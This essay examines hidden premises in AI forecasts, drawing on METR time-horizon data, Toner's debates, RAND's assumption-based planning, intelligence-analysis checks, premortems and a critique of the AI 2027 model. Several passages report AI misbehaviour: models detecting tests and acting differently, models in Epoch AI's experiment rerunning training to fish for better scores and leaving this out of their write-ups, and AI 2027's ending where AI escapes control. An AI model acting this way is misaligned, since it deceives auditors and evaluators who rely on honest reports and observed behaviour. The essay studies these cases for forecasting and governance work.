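# Finding the unstated assumptions in AI forecasts and scenarios, and building a shared vocabulary for AI futures

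## What an unstated assumption is, and why AI forecasts contain so many

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what will happen, usually with a date or a probability, such as "AI will automate most office work by 2030". A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go, with or without a probability. Governments, companies and researchers rely on both when they write laws, set budgets or choose what to study. Both often depend on unstated assumptions, which are premises that a forecast, scenario or proposal needs but that its author never states.

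Those eight words about office work depend on at least six premises. Models must become able to do the tasks in an office day, including those missing from job descriptions. They must also do them reliably. If each step of a twenty-step process goes right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole process goes right only about 36% of the time. Running the models and checking their output must cost less than paying staff. Firms must reorganise around the software before the decade ends, and laws on liability, privacy and professional licensing must allow it. Finally, "automate" must have a definite meaning, because it could refer to tasks or to whole jobs. An office where software drafts every letter and a person reads and signs each one has automated most of its tasks, but perhaps without automating any whole job.

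Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran into the same problem with that word when it asked how far AI had automated AI research. Its staff split the work of a leading AI company's researchers into over sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5. This gives a profile across tasks, not a single moment when the research becomes automated. There is more direct evidence on capability and reliability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group holds its employees to. Anyone who expects most office work to be automated by 2030 must believe that this gap will close soon, and should explain why.

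A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would change the conclusion or make the plan fail. You can find one by supposing that a premise is false and checking whether the conclusion or plan still holds. The same premise can be load-bearing for one conclusion or plan but not for another. For example, if computing stays twice as expensive as the forecaster expected, the office forecast might slip by two years, which would ruin a bet on the date but barely affect a plan to retrain clerks.

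Premises also differ in what would settle them. Measurement can settle a premise about facts, such as what a model costs to run today. Settling a premise about causes, such as that cheaper software will lead firms to cut staff rather than take on more work, requires experiments, historical evidence, or waiting to see what happens. Only agreement can settle what a word means. The fourth kind of premise concerns values, such as how many wrong decisions a benefits office should tolerate, or whether cheaper services make up for lost jobs. A forecast alone may contain few value premises, but a policy proposal always contains at least one, because a prediction about office work can't justify a tax on software without a view of what is worth protecting.

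The essay *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* argues that disputes over AI policy often come from unstated assumptions about facts, even when they look like clashes of values. It compares two views from 2023. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures all of the sun's energy output. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual American economic growth. Two people who hold these views could share every value and still find each other's policies absurd. The essay recommends asking what a writer must believe for their position to make sense.

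That is good advice, but the example doesn't illustrate it cleanly. Christiano gave a probability for an extreme outcome and Cowen gave a best guess at the likely one, and one person could hold both views. Whether policy should follow the likely case or guard against the extreme one is partly a question of values.

### Why premises stay out of sight

Assumptions most often go unstated because they seem obvious to the people who hold them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, publishes a chart showing how long a software task AI models can complete, and researchers, engineers and businesspeople post it constantly. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the subtext of these posts is that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The chart covers only software tasks, so that conclusion assumes they are a good stand-in for office tasks. People who already assume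 this see no need to say it, which leaves other readers to work out the assumption for themselves.

Narratives hide premises in another way, because a story has to follow one path. If a scenario passes ten independent forks and takes a branch with an 80% chance at each, the whole path has only about an 11% chance, yet the prose reads as smoothly as if it were 90%. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence, is the best-known work of this type. Polling experts instead doesn't reveal the premises, because surveys record what people think but not why, as Avin (2024) observes in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*. All the estimates could therefore share the same flaw.

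Quantitative models look more open than stories, since anyone can read the equations, but they bury choices in their parameters. METR's chart is again a good case. Its unit is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the task duration, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed with a given reliability. Unless another rate is given, the figure is for 50%. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the models on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

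p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula contains a premise: difficulty for the AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted the data for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming a straight line. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps and look identical on the chart.

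The standard analysis also assumes, without saying so, that the human task times are known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) let those times vary, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The assumption therefore barely affects claims about the pace of progress, but it matters for a claim that today's AI can do a job of so many hours. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection, that calling progress "exponential" or "stalled" requires a scale on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and AI capability has no such scale.

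### Three debates behind the forecasts

AI forecasts contain too many premises to list, but Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, offers a short map in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI* (2025). She identifies three technical disagreements: how far the current paradigm can go, how much AI can improve AI, and whether future AI will still be a tool. She deliberately leaves out the date of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a term with several competing definitions) and the probability of doom because she finds arguments about them less productive. Each of those numbers depends on many premises. Her three debates are closer to the premises, mostly factual and causal ones, and the evidence from 2026 bears on all three, though unevenly.

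She asks whether the current paradigm, which runs from the early GPT language models to today's reasoning models and agents, is a good branch of the technology tree. In its favour, she notes that the progress of the past 10 to 15 years came from many small and medium improvements without any great break, and that company researchers believed they had several new things to scale up. Against it, she lists invented facts, overconfidence, poor reliability, weak memory between uses, and diminishing returns from the first phase of training. The two camps also interpreted METR's chart differently. It showed that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate was doubling every seven months. Some took this to mean that AI would handle month-long tasks by 2030, while others thought that a 50% success rate on isolated software problems was weak evidence about useful work.

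The trend has continued. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings away, so the same naive extrapolation now puts month-long tasks in 2027. This assumes that the pace holds and that the hours measure the same thing throughout.

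A forecast of AI's time horizon in hours depends on an assumption about which tasks count. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, guessed that it would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model had already reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative. The 27 hours measured in November is close to her January guess, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so we can't tell from it which of her two judgements was right.

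The sceptical reading has held up better on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI models designed for them useful, although newer models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report from work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The paradigm now looks much less likely to hit an early wall than it did when Toner spoke, but the premise that skill on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks still deserves scrutiny.

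Toner traces the debate over AI improving AI to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who argued about sixty years ago that a machine better than people at everything would also be better at building machines, and so would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2025 she cited small early examples, such as a Google system that sped up the training of a Gemini model by 1%. She also named possible bottlenecks: errors that people must catch, a lack of research judgement, and real-world experiments that take time.

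Two results from the autumn of 2026 seem to conflict. One is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers the company that makes the Claude models. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the claim about AI's role.

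Epoch AI's experiment was narrower and easier to inspect. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time each and asked them to invent a training technique. It compared their techniques with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training. Sol also seems to have copied existing work. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper describing the human method still failed to match it, which suggests that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck as well as having them.

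Both results can be true, because METR studied researchers working with AI and Epoch AI studied AI working without researchers. The phrase "AI improves AI" covers both cases, but a forecast of explosive growth usually depends on AI improving AI without people. One invention task is weak evidence about a whole field, and Owen and Bye expect to repeat the test as models improve.

Estimates that build on the figure of two need further assumptions. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that because progress also comes from growing computing power, AI must have sped up algorithmic progress by 2 to 3 times. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In the standard economic model she uses, the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to L^a × C^(1−a), with labour L, computing power C and a = 1/2.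 To multiply the speed by *s* with C unchanged, labour must grow by s^(1/a), which is s² in this case, or 4 to 9 times. Because discoveries get harder as the easy ones are used up, she arrives at perhaps 10 times today. If *a* were 1/3, the 4 to 9 would become 8 to 27. Cotra states her assumption openly and calls the result very uncertain, but a headline that repeats only "ten times" omits the assumed value of *a*.

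Toner takes seriously the view that AI will remain a tool. It describes nearly all AI in use when she spoke, and if it stays true, what matters is who uses the system and for what. But she has doubts, because developers grow these systems by optimisation rather than assembling them from parts they understand, some models detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that act on their own. She suggests a middle position, in which AI resembles a market or a bureaucracy in being a process that keeps optimising for something, whether or not anyone would call it a mind.

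Epoch AI's experiment is also a small piece of evidence here. Both models reran near-identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up left them out. Owen and Bye do not know how much of this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherence. The evidence fits Toner's middle position fairly well, but no experiment will settle the part of this debate that is about the word "tool".

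People who try to fix such arguments have two aims. One is to expose premises, so that a disagreement about 2030 becomes one about something testable, such as reliability. The other is to share terms and scenarios, so that officials and researchers can compare plans without translating. Avin counts such common languages among the main benefits of exploring AI futures, because no tool reliably predicts those futures. Sharing terms depends on exposing premises first. If a government had adopted "automated AI research" as a standard term in October 2026, one department could have planned for faster human researchers and another for their replacement, and the shared term would have made the difference harder to notice.

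## Assumption checks in military planning and intelligence analysis

Around 1990 the US Army was working on Army 21, an attempt to plan how it would fight up to 30 years ahead. Its planners had been extrapolating trends towards one most likely future, which stopped making sense when the Soviet bloc collapsed. Researchers at RAND, a research institute helping the Army, decided to start instead from what the Army's existing plans took for granted, since they could know that. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) turned this idea into a general method with five steps.

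### Assumption-based planning

Dewar and colleagues define an assumption as an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. They deliberately leave its truth out of the definition, because people who hold an assumption firmly enough will insist that it is a fact. They called load-bearing assumptions "important", a label Dewar dropped in the 2002 book *Assumption-Based Planning*. "Our long-range weapons will be effective" is load-bearing because the plan would be in serious trouble if they weren't. "The Army will fight alongside other nations" isn't load-bearing, even though the Army spends heavily on preparing to do so, because the plan would stay the same if it fought alone.

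Dewar and colleagues find assumptions mostly by reading for sentences that record a choice. An army that decides to stress offensive operations has given something up, so it must believe something about the world that makes the trade worthwhile. A promise to produce the highest quality soldiers doesn't help, because no army would choose the opposite. For Army 21, the researchers read the draft doctrine, interviewed the officers who wrote it and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, of which the documents stated 15 and left 8 unstated. In the sample of nine that RAND printed, only unstated assumptions were arguably load-bearing. The sample is small and the researchers chose it, but it fits a plausible pattern in which people write down the premises they have already thought about.

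The second step is to ask which load-bearing assumptions could plausibly fail within the plan's time horizon, so planners need a list of possible changes. To get one, RAND used a Delphi, a survey run in rounds so that no dominant person sways the group. The researchers asked 16 colleagues to imagine waking from a 30-year sleep, knowing only that there had been no major nuclear war. They had to guess the Army's missions, but could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. With so few questions, these experts asked about things they thought might have changed. One question was whether the United States was still the world's policeman. If it wasn't, the assumption that the Army would keep its main role in global stability would fail.

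The remaining steps produce signposts to watch and actions to take. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption becoming more or less vulnerable. It should be unambiguous and hard to fake. A rival fielding a weapon that defeats stealth aircraft is a good signpost. Some assumptions have no such signpost. One workshop tried hard to find a single event that would show the Army losing its global role, and failed.

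A shaping action is meant to control whether the assumption fails, for example by paying for research that keeps long-range weapons effective. A hedging action prepares the organisation for a failure it can't prevent. Dewar and colleagues recommend finding hedges by imagining a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed and working out how the organisation would respond. The oil company Shell did this in the 1980s with a scenario in which the Soviet Union opened up and sold cheap gas to Europe. Shell worked harder to cut the cost of a planned gas platform and stayed out of the rush to buy other oil companies at high prices. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. Shell's case is a good illustration but weak evidence, because people rarely collect the stories of companies that hedged against something that didn't happen.

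### A worked example: relying on outside auditors

Suppose a government plans to require an accredited outside auditor to test each frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, before a company releases it. The plan covers five years.

Each choice in the plan rests on an assumption. Using private auditors rather than civil servants assumes that private firms will have the skills and will stay independent of the companies that pay them. Testing before release assumes that the danger starts at release rather than when the company's own staff begin using the model. Relying on tests assumes that a model behaves the same way during an audit as it will in use. The plan may also assume that audits will be cheap, but that assumption isn't load-bearing, because expensive audits could still work.

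The premise about behaviour is load-bearing, because without it the government learns very little from a pass. It is also vulnerable, because some models already detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which was one of Toner's reasons for doubting that AI will remain a tool. The last three steps therefore apply to this premise.

The auditors could create a signpost by running the same tasks twice, once as an ordinary test and once inside copies of real customer sessions. If the model breaks its rules at least twice as often in the copies in two consecutive audits, the assumption is failing. The government should write that threshold into the plan now to prevent arguments about it later. But a model that also recognises the copies as tests will behave well in both, so equal scores don't show that the assumption is safe. Dewar and colleagues expect most assumptions to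 need several signposts, and a second one here could be a serious incident in ordinary use of a kind that the audit had looked for and not found. They also advise planners to decide who will watch the signposts. The auditors shouldn't do this alone, because they would have to report that their own product no longer works.

One shaping action is to make accreditation conditional on companies giving auditors records of real use and access to the model's internal workings. The records would let auditors design tests that closely resemble real use. Access to the internal workings would let them look for signs that the model has detected a test.

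A planner can find a hedge by imagining that it is 2031 and a certified model has done serious harm that its audit missed. The regulator would want the legal power to suspend a model already on sale, and would want the hospitals and banks that depend on it to have a fallback. Passing that power into law and requiring a fallback today are both hedging actions.

To decide which actions can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask whether there will be warning that the assumption is failing, and whether it will come early enough for the action to take effect. If there will be no warning, they ask whether the organisation could act quickly enough after the failure. A model that recognises tests may give no warning, and legislation is slow, so the government should legislate for the suspension power now. Hiring more incident investigators can probably wait until a signpost appears. The Center for Security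 and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, has adapted the method to real proposals for governing AI.

### Setting rival groups against each other

The management scholars Richard Mason and Ian Mitroff developed strategic assumption surfacing and testing, which compares rival plans rather than examining a single plan, as assumption-based planning does. *Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST)* (Gass and Harris, 2001) describes how each subgroup advocates a different strategy and identifies the assumptions on which that strategy depends. The groups then reunite to debate the differences.

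The groups work separately at first. *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing*, a guide from the Institute for Manufacturing, suggests that each group start by naming as many stakeholders as it can, to help it identify assumptions. The group then drops any assumption whose opposite, if true, would have no significant bearing on the issue. This is nearly the same test as RAND's. The group places the remaining assumptions on a grid, with importance on one axis and certainty on the other. Assumptions that are both important and uncertain deserve the most attention, because the strategy depends on them and they may be false.

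In the audit example, one group could argue for outside auditors and another for letting victims sue the developer. The first group assumes that testers can find dangers before release, and the second assumes that courts can trace a harm to a particular model. Each group will probably mark its own assumption as certain, and the other will disagree. When an assumption moves across the grid in this way, the group has found something it had been treating as a fact.

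According to Gass and Harris, the debate aims for a compromise on assumptions, from which the groups can derive a strategy they all accept. Compromise works for premises about values, but it is a bad way to settle factual ones, because nobody has evidence for a compromise between "tests catch most dangers" and "tests catch few". The groups would do better to agree on what measurement would decide between the two claims.

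### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts usually produce judgements rather than plans, for instance that a government will not invade its neighbour, and their readers need to know what those judgements rest on. *Review of Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Sheen, 2023) describes how Doug MacEachin, a senior CIA manager, promoted "linchpin analysis", which required analysts to spell out the assumptions underlying an argument, called linchpins. He chose muscular words because many of his colleagues disliked academic ones.

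The commission that investigated the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction found that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions" (quoted by RAND researchers). Since 2004, US law has required intelligence agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for organising analysis and making it visible. One such technique is the key assumptions check. In a typical version, described in IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, a group that includes outsiders lists the assumptions behind a judgement, criticises them, and sorts them into supported, uncertain and unsupported.

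*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce, describes a CIA paper built around an assumption check. The paper's writers took a widely shared judgement and found four key assumptions beneath it. For each assumption, they weighed the evidence on both sides, noted what they didn't know, and worked out what would follow if it were wrong. They also asked whether it had once been true but no longer was. An appendix recorded their confidence in each assumption, any dissent, and how much the conclusion depended on that assumption.

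This check suits a forecast better than RAND's full method does, because a forecaster often has no shaping or hedging to do. In the claim that AI will automate most office work by 2030, the premise about reliability would be "unsupported" for now, since none of the six models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff. The premise that firms will reorganise in time would be "uncertain".

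### What the tests found

The Army and the intelligence agencies adopted these techniques without waiting for evidence that they work. Dewar and colleagues concede that no short-term test can prove the value of a planning method, and that following one plan for years can't either unless a competing plan runs beside it. They settle for asking whether planners find the method useful, and by that measure call it a success. This is a weak test, because a group can enjoy an exercise and still miss important assumptions.

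The intelligence techniques have a similar history. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) argues that they spread because influential people endorsed them. Its main example is Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who devised the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists evidence in rows and rival explanations in columns, then marks how consistent each item is with each explanation. When someone proposed testing the technique in 2010, Heuer replied that he would be inclined to ignore any experiment that did not exactly replicate how the agencies used it, and would instead "stick with my common sense judgment".

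Many analysts still did not use the techniques. Coulthart (2015), in *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency, and a third said they never used them. Artner and colleagues looked at 29 of the CIA's longer papers from two weeks in July 2014 and found that only six explicitly used one. Among papers from the CIA and other agencies, those that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while many of the rest assumed that present trends would continue. But the reviewers judged the papers' quality, not their accuracy, and analysts who are already open to alternatives may be more likely to choose the techniques.

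Coulthart also reviewed the research on 12 core techniques, using a random sample of more than 2,000 studies. He found moderate to strong evidence for three: brainstorming, devil's advocacy (assigning someone to argue against the favoured view) and the analysis of competing hypotheses. The key assumptions check was not one of the three, and none of the experiments that Artner and colleagues describe tested it. Coulthart's finding that conflict tends to improve analysis gives some indirect support to Mason and Mitroff's method. The literature on devil's advocacy is less favourable than his review suggests, since Artner and colleagues cite studies in which it left people more confident in the view they started with.

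The analysis of competing hypotheses has been tested more than the other techniques, with poor results. Two experiments at military intelligence centres were published in 2000; one showed a marked gain in accuracy and the other almost none. In a 2004 experiment, the technique reduced confirmation bias, the habit of reading evidence as support for what one already believes, but only among people without an intelligence background. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts who had just learned the technique with colleagues from the same cohort who had not, and the untrained group was slightly more accurate. Accuracy did improve when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the mean error by 61%. The study used only one task, but it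 tested the technique itself with working analysts, so its results are hard to dismiss.

Averaging is no substitute for an assumption check, however, since it keeps any error that everyone shares.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The premortem is simpler, and experimenters have studied it more directly. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007). A leader asks the team to imagine that its project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the lists run out, and the leader revises the plan. Because the exercise treats the failure as certain, people can raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

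Klein supported the premortem with a 1989 experiment which, he wrote, showed that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for it. Collins, in *The premortem*, points out that this misreports the experiment, in which people produced about 30% more reasons and nobody assessed whether the reasons were any good.

Later studies also found that the premortem lowers confidence. In a 2010 experiment that Collins describes, 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and the premortem cut their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. When the students went on to write solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a large effect with 53 students and a cybersecurity plan (d = 0.81, about four-fifths of a standard deviation). A second experiment, with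 43 students, found no difference between doing the premortem alone and in a group.

Lower confidence after a premortem is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. Mandel and Tetlock cite studies in which intelligence analysts were underconfident, and they worry that constant warnings about overconfidence will make analysts even more underconfident.

There is less evidence on whether premortems improve plans, but it is more encouraging. In a 2016 experiment, also described by Collins, teams drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the experimenters knew what had gone wrong. Teams that used a premortem found more risks that a panel of senior faculty rated both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the rare, serious problems that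 the real project had missed. Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, had 52 Army cadets plan and run six short field exercises in teams. They committed fewer fouls with a premortem than with the standard military review, and took no longer. In a second experiment, with 72 people, the premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than imagining the worst case. In a third, with 82, it produced more reasons.

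*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports the largest set of studies, four in all, in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their confidence, but it also led them to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck. They were no more likely than the comparison groups to do anything to improve their results. The finding may not carry over to teams with a shared plan, because the participants were individuals with personal goals. If it does, officials running a premortem on the audit plan might write that a foreign company released a dangerous model, and leave out that their own ministry never paid for enough auditors. A leader could ask for a separate list of failures that the ministry itself would have caused, although none of these studies tried that.

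### The assumptions that everyone in the room shares

The main objection to all these techniques is that people list the assumptions they already doubt. A premise that nobody in the group has ever questioned doesn't get listed, and a long list can then make the group more confident. People also leave out premises they recognize but would rather not discuss. Dewar and colleagues found an example in the Army's own documents, which were written on the assumption that there would still be a separate Army in 15 years.

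Defenders of the techniques reply that this is why the techniques use outsiders and opposed groups. Dewar and colleagues want people who know the organisation well for the first step, because finding its assumptions takes detailed knowledge. For the second step, they think it almost better to use outsiders, who are freer to imagine changes that insiders would dismiss. Mason and Mitroff's opposed groups have a motive to attack premises that a friendly reviewer would let pass.

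The reply is good but incomplete, because outsiders often have more in common with the group than they appear to. All 16 people in RAND's Delphi worked at RAND, and almost half were serving Army officers on assignment there. Opposed groups also expose only the assumptions on which they differ. In the audit example, those who want auditors and those who want lawsuits could argue at length without noticing that both expect the harm to come after release. Finding that premise would take someone who worries about what companies do with models they never sell, and the organisers would have to suspect the gap before they thought to invite that person. Coulthart's review found that working face to face makes people less creative, which suggests an easy precaution. Participants should write their lists alone, before they hear one another's assumptions.

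## The growth curve inside the AI 2027 timeline model

Army planners and intelligence analysts look for assumptions in prose. Assumptions in a quantitative model are easier to test, because anyone with the code can change a number and rerun the forecast. Critics did this publicly with the timeline model behind AI 2027.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at almost every mental task. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's text to make it engaging. The group first wrote a "race" ending, in which AI escapes human control and kills everyone, and then a more hopeful "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and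 comments from more than 100 people, and some members of the group later wrote an essay with critics.

The title "AI 2027" has misled many readers. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians were somewhat later. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode can come well before the median, the year by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

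### How the model works

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. It doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running. In the AI 2027 scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in early 2027 and research speeds up sharply afterwards.

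Their simpler method extends METR's chart from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. Each forecaster chose the horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's tasks. Eli Lifland chose ten working years, about 80 times Nikola Jurkovic's choice of a month and a half. They set the current doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9, as a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months and its figure of 3.5 months since 2024.

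The forecasters then make two smaller adjustments. They add about four months for making the system fast and cheap enough, and subtract about one month because companies have better models in-house than they sell. They also assume that AI speeds up AI research along the way, which makes every date earlier. A computer then draws values for the uncertain quantities thousands of times and records when the superhuman coder arrives in each run.

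The second method, which Lifland trusts more, starts from the date when AI matches the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. It then adds the time needed to close a list of gaps between those tasks and real work. For example, Lifland allowed six months for AI to learn to work without ready-made tests and clear instructions. The largest gap is the time horizon, so the growth curve also affects this method, though less.

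The first method gave both forecasters a median of 2027. The second gave 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Once they accounted for factors outside the models, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters they recruited arrived at 2033.

### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecasters also estimated how likely the doubling time was to change. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would stay constant, 45% that growth would be "superexponential", with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that doublings would get longer. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%.

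The superexponential curve has a property that is easy to miss in the words "10% less". Let the first doubling take T months and each later one take a fraction r of the time of the one before. The time for n doublings is

S = T + Tr + Tr² + … + Tr^(n−1)

Multiplying by r and subtracting removes all but two terms, S − rS = T − Tr^n, so

S = T(1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

When r is less than 1, r^n approaches zero as n grows but never reaches it, so the total stays below T/(1 − r) however many doublings it covers. With T = 4.5 months and r = 0.9, that limit is 45 months. The model therefore reaches every finite horizon, even a million years, before month 45.

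Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and the target is a working month of 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings away. The superexponential curve reaches the target in about 24 months, compared with 33 months for constant doublings.

Starting at one minute instead of one hour, constant doublings take 60 months to reach the same target, almost twice as long as before, but the superexponential curve takes only 34. Starting at 15 nanoseconds, constant doublings take 17 years and the superexponential curve takes just under 45 months. A forecast that uses the superexponential curve therefore depends very little on how capable AI is today.

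In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal made this point in a long critique of the model. One reader had already run the code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still 2026. The median moved to 2035, though, presumably because the runs with constant doublings were delayed much more. Titotal also objected that r was exactly 0.9 in every superexponential run, although the result depended heavily on r and the supplement gave little reason for choosing that value.

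The data gave little basis for choosing a curve. Titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's results, and both matched about equally well. By 2030, one had reached an infinite horizon, while the other had reached a horizon of only a few months.

Lifland and Jurkovic cited the faster doubling since 2024 as evidence for acceleration, but warned that it rested on few data points. Fithian later found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. The best models crossed that range between early 2024 and early 2025, as their horizon rose from a few minutes to about an hour, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from METR's scale.

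### The authors' reply

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts several corrections but rejects the main conclusion. The project paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important mistake was a bug that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing it moved the median by nine months. All the corrections from titotal and Peter Johnson, another critic, plus a few of the project's own, moved Lifland's median under the first method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

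Most of that change had little to do with the growth curve. Lifland listed the effect of each correction he made in May 2025. The largest, 13 months, came from a better treatment of diminishing returns in software research. Letting the shrinking doublings begin later in some runs added five months, and giving r a range instead of a fixed value added one. r may still matter despite that small effect, because spreading its values evenly around the old one produces more early dates and more late ones, which can leave the median unchanged.

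Titotal had also found that without the assumed help from AI in research, Lifland's median under the second method moved four years later. The model therefore had two assumptions that made its forecast earlier, and the critique is best known for the one that the corrections affected less.

The project gives two arguments for the curve, and now thinks it should have assigned the curve more than 45%. The first is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR measures tasks by how long people take. If such an AI is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The second is that long tasks depend mostly on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, while short ones depend on specialised knowledge. An AI that has learned to manage a four-month project may need to learn little more to manage an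 eight-month one.

The first argument is sound if such an AI will exist, but it doesn't establish when the curve bends. Growth could stay exponential until horizons reach years and only then shoot upwards, a possibility the AI Futures Project calls conceivable but less likely. A commenter on the project's blog also disputed the premise, arguing that an AI could outdo any person with a finite horizon longer than a human working life. The second argument does bear on timing, but it rests on intuition. Lifland tested his intuition by estimating how hard various jumps in horizon would be, then calculating the value of r those estimates implied. Comparing hours with weeks gave about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. With T at 4.5 months, the limit would be 64 months if r were 0.93 throughout and 15 months if it were 0.7.

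The project's better answer to the nanosecond objection is that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because if doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, they should be harder for a less capable AI. In the example above, a model with a horizon of one minute would need about 8.4 months for its next doubling instead of 4.5, and would reach 167 hours after 63 months instead of 34. With this adjustment, the starting point matters a great deal. Titotal's test is a fair criticism of how the code behaved when someone changed only one number, but it doesn't show that the idea of shrinking doublings is absurd.

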